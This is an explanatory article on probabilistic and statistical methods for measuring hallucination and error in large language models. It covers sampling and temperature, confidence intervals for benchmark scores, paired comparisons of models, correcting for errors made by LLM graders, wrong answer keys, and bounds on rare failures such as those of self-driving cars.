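# Probabilistic and statistical methods for diagnosing hallucination and error in large neural models

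## Kinds of error and the probability needed to describe them

A large language model is a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers) that produces text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and all sometimes give fluent, specific answers that are false. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained by giving a reply such as "I don't know".

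Statistics helps with four questions about such answers: how often a model errs, why it errs, which answers are wrong, and what limit on its errors anyone can guarantee. A good answer to one can be useless for another. A hospital that knows its model gets 4% of drug doses wrong still does not know which doses to check. A detector (a method that scores individual answers by how likely they are to be wrong) may rank the worst doses first, but the hospital may still not know how many wrong doses rank lower.

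The same statistical questions arise outside text, as when an image classifier mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue or a driving system misses a pedestrian. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination and uncertainty as problems shared by language, image and video models.

### A probability for every text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next.

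These are conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B): the share of B cases in which A also holds. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.3 as the first word, "is" 0.9 after "It", and "Canberra" 0.8 after "It is". The reply "It is Canberra" then has probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. Much of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same answer, such as the single word "Canberra", so the probability of one text is a poor measure of the total probability the model gives to its meaning.

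At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this choice to throwing a dart at a line divided into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next step. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different replies.

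A setting called temperature, T, changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T), with the sum over all tokens u.

Three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those probabilities at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the most likely token is always chosen, which is called greedy decoding. At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some chance of being chosen, and small chances add up over a long reply. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. The probability that a 500-token reply contains none of them is then 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million. Most systems therefore also remove the least likely tokens before sampling.

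This machinery does not include a probability that a statement is true. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to make its training text as probable as possible. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, expresses this as minimising the average of −log p(x) over training texts x. Aboulalaâ points out that this objective makes no reference to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical. Typical statements are often true, because people write down many true things, but popular misconceptions are typical too.

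Someone outside the model has to judge which texts are true. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E, and define the model's error rate as the probability that a text drawn from the model is in E. For one person's birthday, V contains the correct date and any honest abstention, and E contains the other 364 dates. With a prompt, the same definition applies to P(response | question).

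When a model can abstain, its error rate can be calculated over all questions or only over those it answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on 20, it errs on 20% of all questions. Its probability of error given that it answers is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. Both figures are correct, but readers cannot compare a paper's error rate with others unless they know which one it reports.

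### Names for wrong answers

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and later writers extended it to factual falsehoods of every sort, which made the term ambiguous. In an example from the paper, a model is told in its prompt that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization would count this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who works on general question answering would count it as correct.

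Their remedy is to name the reference against which a claim is judged, and to state which source takes precedence when two conflict. The reference is usually either the prompt or the world. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines *faithfulness* as agreement with the input and *factuality* as agreement with real-world knowledge. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the prompt.

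Many papers call an error that contradicts the prompt "intrinsic" and contrast it with an "extrinsic" error, but the meaning of "extrinsic" varies. In work on summaries, it covers statements that cannot be confirmed from the source, some of which are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality.

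Another way to sort errors is to ask the model the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, because it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Given identical instructions, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A blog post of the same title from OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, describes how to test for this by repeating the prompt with a new seed and checking whether the answer changes.

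A systematic error is a false answer that the model gives consistently, for instance because its training data repeat a misconception. To identify such errors, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took the model's greedy answer, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and labelled an error self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They counted errors on science and trivia questions across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the trend may not extend to current ones, but it is a reason not to assume that scale removes both kinds of error together.

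Two papers co-authored by Yarin Gal define "confabulation" differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for an error that no rephrasing, change of instruction or change of sampling settings will correct. If any of these recovers the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error is a semantic illusion under this scheme, but in the other paper Farquhar and colleagues treat it as the paradigm example of a confabulation. Their test is whether the answers vary, while Kim, Gal and colleagues test whether any of the answers is right. A model that produces a new wrong answer every time can therefore count as confabulating under both definitions.

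The pattern of a model's answers also does not settle the cause of an error. In the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times and answered 2 or 3 each time, though the correct count is 1. The error looks arbitrary on the repeat test because the answers vary, but it has a stable source, since the model processes text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters.

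### Samples, tests and detectors

Nobody can put every possible question to a model, so researchers compute an estimate from a random sample, in which chance alone decides which cases are included. The true value is what they would find if they could examine every case. Because the estimate varies from sample to sample while the true value is fixed, an estimate needs some statement of how far off it may be. Researchers can sample many questions of one type and take a single answer to each, which estimates the model's error rate for that type of question, or they can sample many answers to a single question, which estimates the model's distribution of answers to that question. Treating one of these quantities as the other causes much confusion.

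A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether data are too surprising to attribute to chance. The tester starts from a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, such as that a new model errs exactly as often as the old one. She then computes the p-value, which is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a limit she chose beforehand (often 5%), she rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and keeping a false one is a false negative. A stricter limit makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common, while more data can reduce both. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data, but its calculation already assumes that the null hypothesis is true.

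Detectors follow the same logic. A detector treats an answer as right by default and flags it when its suspicion score passes a threshold. Flagging a right answer is a false positive, and failing to flag a wrong one is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

Researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without first choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. For example, suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four right answers score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average,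 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC does not account for how common errors are, which affects how often users will find that a flagged answer is actually wrong. For example, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 30% of its flags are justified. If 400 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same detector flags 320 wrong answers and 60 right ones, so 84% of its flags are justified.

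### One birthday question, asked ten times

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer in day-month form and only if it knew. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose someone continues until they have ten answers, each from a fresh conversation at temperature 1, so that no answer influences the next. An invented tally follows.

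| Date given | Times out of ten | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 03-07 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 15-06 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 01-01 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 12-04 | 1 | 0.1 |

The right-hand column gives only a rough estimate of the model's distribution over dates, because it is based on ten draws. If 03-07 had a true probability of 0.2, it would still appear four or more times in about 12% of runs of ten draws; with a true probability of 0.65, it would appear four or fewer times in about 9%. The sample can rule out the model having one firm answer, since a date with a probability of 0.9 would appear four or fewer times in only about one in 6,800 runs.

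We can also put a lower limit on the model's error rate without knowing the birthday. Only one date can be right, so the model's chance of answering correctly cannot exceed the probability of its most common answer. If that probability is about 0.4, the model is wrong at least about 60% of the time. Semantic entropy, a measure of how far repeated answers spread over different meanings, uses the fact that disagreement among answers sets a minimum error rate.

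But this is only a lower bound on the error rate. The tally doesn't show whether 03-07, or any of the other three dates, is the birthday. None of them is, because the birthday is in autumn and none of the dates are, so all ten answers in this run are wrong. Taking the most frequent answer would not have helped, and detecting the error required knowing the season from a source outside the model.

If all ten answers had been 03-07, the floor would have dropped to about zero, and the reader would know even less about the truth. Ten identical answers could be right, as with a well-known birthday, or wrong because of a systematic error. They also would not prove that the model always gives that date, since a model that gives it three times in four would still give it ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

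A low temperature can produce this agreement on its own. If each date is treated as a single token with the estimated probabilities above, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of 03-07 from 0.4 to about 0.95, and all ten answers then agree in more than half of all runs. An apparent confabulation becomes an apparent systematic error, although the model is the same and still lacks the information. Farquhar and colleagues sampled their repeated answers at temperature 1 and Tan and colleagues at 0.5, so the line between arbitrary and consistent errors falls in slightly different places in the two papers.

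## Estimating an error rate from a test set

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how often the model would err on similar questions, rather than on those particular ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, which makes the score an estimate with a margin of error.

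The population is partly a fiction, since nobody draws benchmark questions at random. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics by inviting experts they knew, and they acknowledge that this influenced the mix of topics. A margin of error accounts for random variation in which questions are drawn, but not for a collection method that favours some topics.

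### The standard error

Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the true error rate is p, the scores average p, and their variance (the average squared distance from that average) is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the number of wrong answers among n questions has variance np(1−p). Dividing that number by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The standard error, roughly the typical distance between estimate and truth, is the square root of the result:

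SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

Since p is unknown, researchers use the observed rate p̂ to calculate the standard error (SE). By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores closely follows a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. A model that gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong has an observed error rate of 10% and a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so its interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. Halving the interval's width would take 4,000 questions.

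The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

### Small test sets and rare errors

The best system in TheoPhysEval, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The formula gives an error rate of 2% with an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low as well.

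Suppose the true error rate is 2%. In about 36% of 50-question tests, the model makes no errors, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which excludes the true rate. Across all such tests, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

The problem is smaller for moderate error rates, but it remains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers with replacement and measures how the estimate varies, also produced intervals that contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

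Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval avoids computing the standard error from the observed rate. It keeps every candidate rate p for which the observed rate lies within z = 1.96 of p's own standard errors, that is, |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1−p)/n). Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For one error in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%.

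The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate is before seeing the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after k errors in n questions the updated distribution is Beta(1+k, 1+n−k), and the interval is its middle 95%. One error in 50 gives Beta(2, 50) and an interval from 0.5% to 10.4%, nearly the same as Wilson's. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Many readers mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

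Miller recommends the normal-approximation formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They still argue for replacing it because the alternatives take one line of code and do no worse on large test sets, so nobody has to decide whether a test set is large enough for the formula to work.

### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. If a model misreads the passage, it tends to get several of the questions about it wrong.

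Let each group contain m questions, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same group. The variance of a group's total is then m·p(1−p) from the individual questions plus m(m−1)·ρ·p(1−p) from the pairs. Compared with independent questions, the variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m−1)ρ

Suppose the 1,000 questions above form 100 groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which multiplies the standard error by √3.7, from 0.95 to 1.8 percentage points. The interval widens to 6.4%–13.6%. The 1,000 questions carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

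This correlation is realistic. The MGSM test has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the standard error on MGSM was 1.88 times the naive figure, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect of grouping therefore does not depend only on the number of questions per passage.

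Researchers do not need to know ρ to make the adjustment. To get the square of Miller's clustered standard error, they multiply the two deviations from the overall average for every pair of questions within a group, sum these products, divide by n², and add the result to the squared naive error. This estimate needs a fair number of groups, and it still gave intervals that were too narrow in Bowyer and colleagues' small simulated test sets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own error rate, varying around an overall rate, reached the intended coverage at every sample size.

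### Several answers to each question

Chance enters through the sampling of answers as well as the choice of questions. Let x be the model's probability of error on a given question. If researchers average K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the estimated error rate is

[Var(x) + E(x(1−x))/K] / n

where E means the average over questions. The first term reflects how much questions differ in difficulty, and extra answers do nothing to it. In Miller's example x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the terms 1/12 and 1/6 for a single answer. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four by a half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. The K answers to one question also form a group, so an analyst who counts them as separate questions makes the clustering mistake again.

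Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness, even though this may take less computation than repeated sampling. If the questions in his example are true/false, greedy decoding turns each into a certain success or a certain failure, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at temperature 1, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the error rate. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model errs on 1/3 of questions at temperature 1 and on 1/4 under greedy decoding.

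Whether the margin of error should include the first term depends on which kind of accuracy the researcher wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the fixed questions in the set, so its margin of error includes only variation between answers. Generalized accuracy is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, so its margin also includes variation from the draw of questions, which makes the intervals wider. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

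### Comparing models

When two models answer the same questions, the analyst can compare them question by question. A hypothetical result for 1,000 questions shows why this helps.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 880 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 40 | 60 |

Model A errs on 10% of 1,000 questions and model B on 8% of the same questions. If the analyst treats the two rates as separate samples, the squared standard errors add, and the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.28 points and a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant. But the models agree on 940 of the questions, and these provide no evidence about which model is better. If the analyst instead computes the difference on each question and averages the results, the standard error falls to 0.77 points and the 2-point difference is significant. McNemar's test uses only the 60 questions on which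 exactly one model failed. Model A failed 40 of these and model B failed 20. If the models were equally good, each would fail about half of them, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

A paired comparison can still be inconclusive when the test is very small. In TheoPhysEval, Claude Opus 5.5 with web access solved 46 problems, and Astra solved those and three others, for a total of 49. If the two systems were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same system a quarter of the time, so this result does not establish that Astra is better. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems, all of which Astra also solved. If those two systems were equally good, the chance of all 15 disagreements favoring the same one would be about 1 in 16,000.

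Researchers can work out beforehand how many questions they need. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a paired comparison with significance level 5% and power 80%, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the per-question differences. With V = 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. In the invented comparison V is about 0.06, so a 2-point difference takes about 1,170 questions and a 1-point difference about 4,700. Extra answers per question help if answers vary a lot: in another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

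A leaderboard of nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false positives on average. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it declares significant.

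Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's procedure to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. The published scores did not include results for individual questions, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as independent samples. A paired test might well have found some of these gaps significant.

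### Separating difficulty from ability

An average score mixes the ability of the model with the difficulty of the questions. Item response models, which testing organisations developed for human exams, estimate the two separately. In the simplest version, each model j has an ability a and each question i a difficulty d, and

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aⱼ − dᵢ))

A model with ability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4. Because the results from all the models are used together to place every question on the same scale, analysts can compare models that answered different but overlapping sets of questions.

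A generalized linear mixed model adds the assumption that the difficulties are random draws, usually from a normal distribution with a spread estimated from the data. Averaging the success probability over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy. NIST fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages but had narrower intervals.

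The fitted models also show where errors come from. A group of language models averaged about 83% accuracy on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the language models gave more consistent results across repeats of a question, and their accuracy varied more from question to question. A model tends to fail the same table problems each time, so repeating a question gives a researcher less information there than on the logic problems. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

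The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. Describing each model with a single ability number assumes that the same questions are hard for every model. That assumption fails if one model is strong in chemistry and another in physics, and analysts can check it against the data. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right is worth rechecking, because its answer key may be wrong.

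### Correcting for a grader that errs

The calculations so far assume that every answer was graded correctly. For free-form answers, the grader is now often another language model. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes automated grading as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. A grader's mistakes do not average out as the test grows, so a large test can give a precise but inaccurate estimate of the error rate.

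Two rates describe the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. (Much of the literature on model graders treats "correct" as the positive result, which swaps the two names.) The flagged answers consist of wrong answers that the grader caught and right answers that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

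Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95 flags 12% of a model's answers. The true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.80, or 8.75%. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader flags about 74 of the 88 wrong ones and 46 of the 912 right ones.

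Nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. Researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the grader have marked, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With r for the true rate, f for the flagged rate among n answers, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and w wrong and c correct answers in the calibration set, it is

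[f(1−f)/n + r²·Se(1−Se)/w + (1−r)²·Sp(1−Sp)/c] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

If the 12% came from 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, the standard error is 2.8 points. Ignoring the grader's errors would give 1.0. Grading a million more answers would only lower the 2.8 to 2.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the human labels unevenly between wrong and right answers. In this example, using 40 wrong and 160 right answers lowers the standard error to 2.4.

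But if the researchers had ignored the grader and used only human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers, the standard error would have been 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction works best when the grader is accurate and the true rate is near 50%, so it helps least when errors are rare.

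The formula can also fail completely. If the grader in the example flagged only 4% of answers, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce, the estimated error rate would be negative. If a grader flags nothing, the formula has no flags to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader monitoring transaction agents that flagged nothing, and concludes that only independent human labels could then bound the true error rate.

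When a model judges grouped data, the error estimate needs to account for both the grouping and the judge's mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points raised by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On the calibration set, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (its specificity). To get an interval for the corrected rate, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing 82 whole papers with replacement and new random values for the sensitivity and specificity. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

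### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more efficiently. The researcher runs the grader on all answers, has people mark a random sample of them, and uses that sample to measure how far the grader is off:

estimate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, people find 17 wrong answers (8.5%). The grader flags 23 (11.5%), of which 14 are wrong and 9 are correct. The grader's rate is 3 percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 12 − 3 = 9%. Its standard error is about 1.75 points, compared with 2.0 for the human labels alone.

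A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader only as much weight as it has earned. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the previous formula, and setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from human labels alone. The value that minimises the variance here is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 8.8% with a standard error of 1.5 points. A researcher using only human labels would need about 360 of them to be that precise. If the grader is useless, the best λ is about zero and the result is close to the human-only estimate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero.

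Lee and colleagues simulated a calibration set with a different error rate from the test set, as happens when researchers reuse old labels. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate did not, because it only requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. This seems to support labelling one set of answers and using it to correct every model's scores.

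Fiedler shows that correcting scores with a shared calibration set can make a comparison worse when the grader's error rates differ between models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected scores from two graders put it 12 or 13 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one calibration set for both models, widened that gap to 33 points for one grader and 21.8 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. For the first grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this quantity, so when it is small, any mismatch between models grows several times over.

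PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model and weakening the conclusion when they are poor or differ between models. For a single model, the safest design is to have people mark a fresh random sample of that model's own answers, because the model's error rate and the grader's pattern of mistakes are then the same in the sample as in the rest of the answers.

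### Wrong answer keys

Human labels and answer keys also contain mistakes. Astra failed one problem in Chandra and colleagues' final count, but they had at first marked it wrong on several others. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those other problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After correction, Astra's answers to all of them were right.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 they reviewed, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 from the grader and 19 from the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3%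 to 78.7%. The two figures cover different questions because the physicists removed 86 of the 202.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and a model's answer never matches a wrong key. A model with a true error rate of 20% then appears to err on 22.4% of questions, which is a small distortion. A model with a true error rate of 1% appears to err on 4%, and three quarters of those apparent errors come from the key. Adding questions does not remove this bias, because the intervals from earlier in this section narrow around 4% rather than the true 1%.

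Choosing which answers to recheck can introduce bias. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. This review could find correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, but not wrong answers that it had accepted, so it could only lower the estimated error rate. Rechecking a random sample of the accepted answers as well would give an estimate of how many errors the grader had missed.

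## Rare failures and failures over long tasks

The formulas in the previous section work best when the model makes some errors on the test set. But many of the most serious failures, such as a fatal crash or usable instructions for a chemical weapon, may never occur during testing, even when their true rate is unacceptably high.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

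(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1−p) is approximately −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the failure rate could still be 1%, because a system with that rate has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

A model that gives no dangerous answer to 10,000 test prompts could still fail on as many as 3 prompts in 10,000, which is 300,000 failures in a billion prompts. Lowering this limit to one in a billion would take three billion test prompts without a failure. The test prompts must also be independent draws from the conditions of use, so 300 repeats of one harmless prompt give no evidence about other prompts.

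*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016).

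Waymo has now driven 271 million driverless miles, almost exactly RAND's distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's own analysis, in which its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same result as a percentage. But this distance would meet RAND's standard for deaths only if there had been none. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of causing none. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

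The estimate for injury crashes is much more precise. If the reduction of 841 is 82% of the human figure, the human figure is about 1,026 and Waymo's is about 185. The standard deviation of a count of rare, independent events is roughly the square root of the count, so the 95% margin on 185 is about 27, and the reduction lies between 79% and 85%. In general, the relative margin is 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, regardless of mileage. Fortune put US road casualties in 2013 at 2.29 million injuries and 32,028 deaths over about 3 trillion miles. At those rates, 96 injuries take about 126 million miles and 96 deaths take almost 9 billion.

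An independent study of about 50 million miles was already informative. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or about 64 crashes where humans would have had 203. Serious crashes are rarer, so the 95% reduction in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) has a wider relative margin of error than a figure for all injury crashes over the same miles. These margins account only for chance, not for any difference between the roads Waymo uses and those behind the human figure. Calculating them also involves treating all the miles as evidence about one system, although its software may have changed along the way.

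### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

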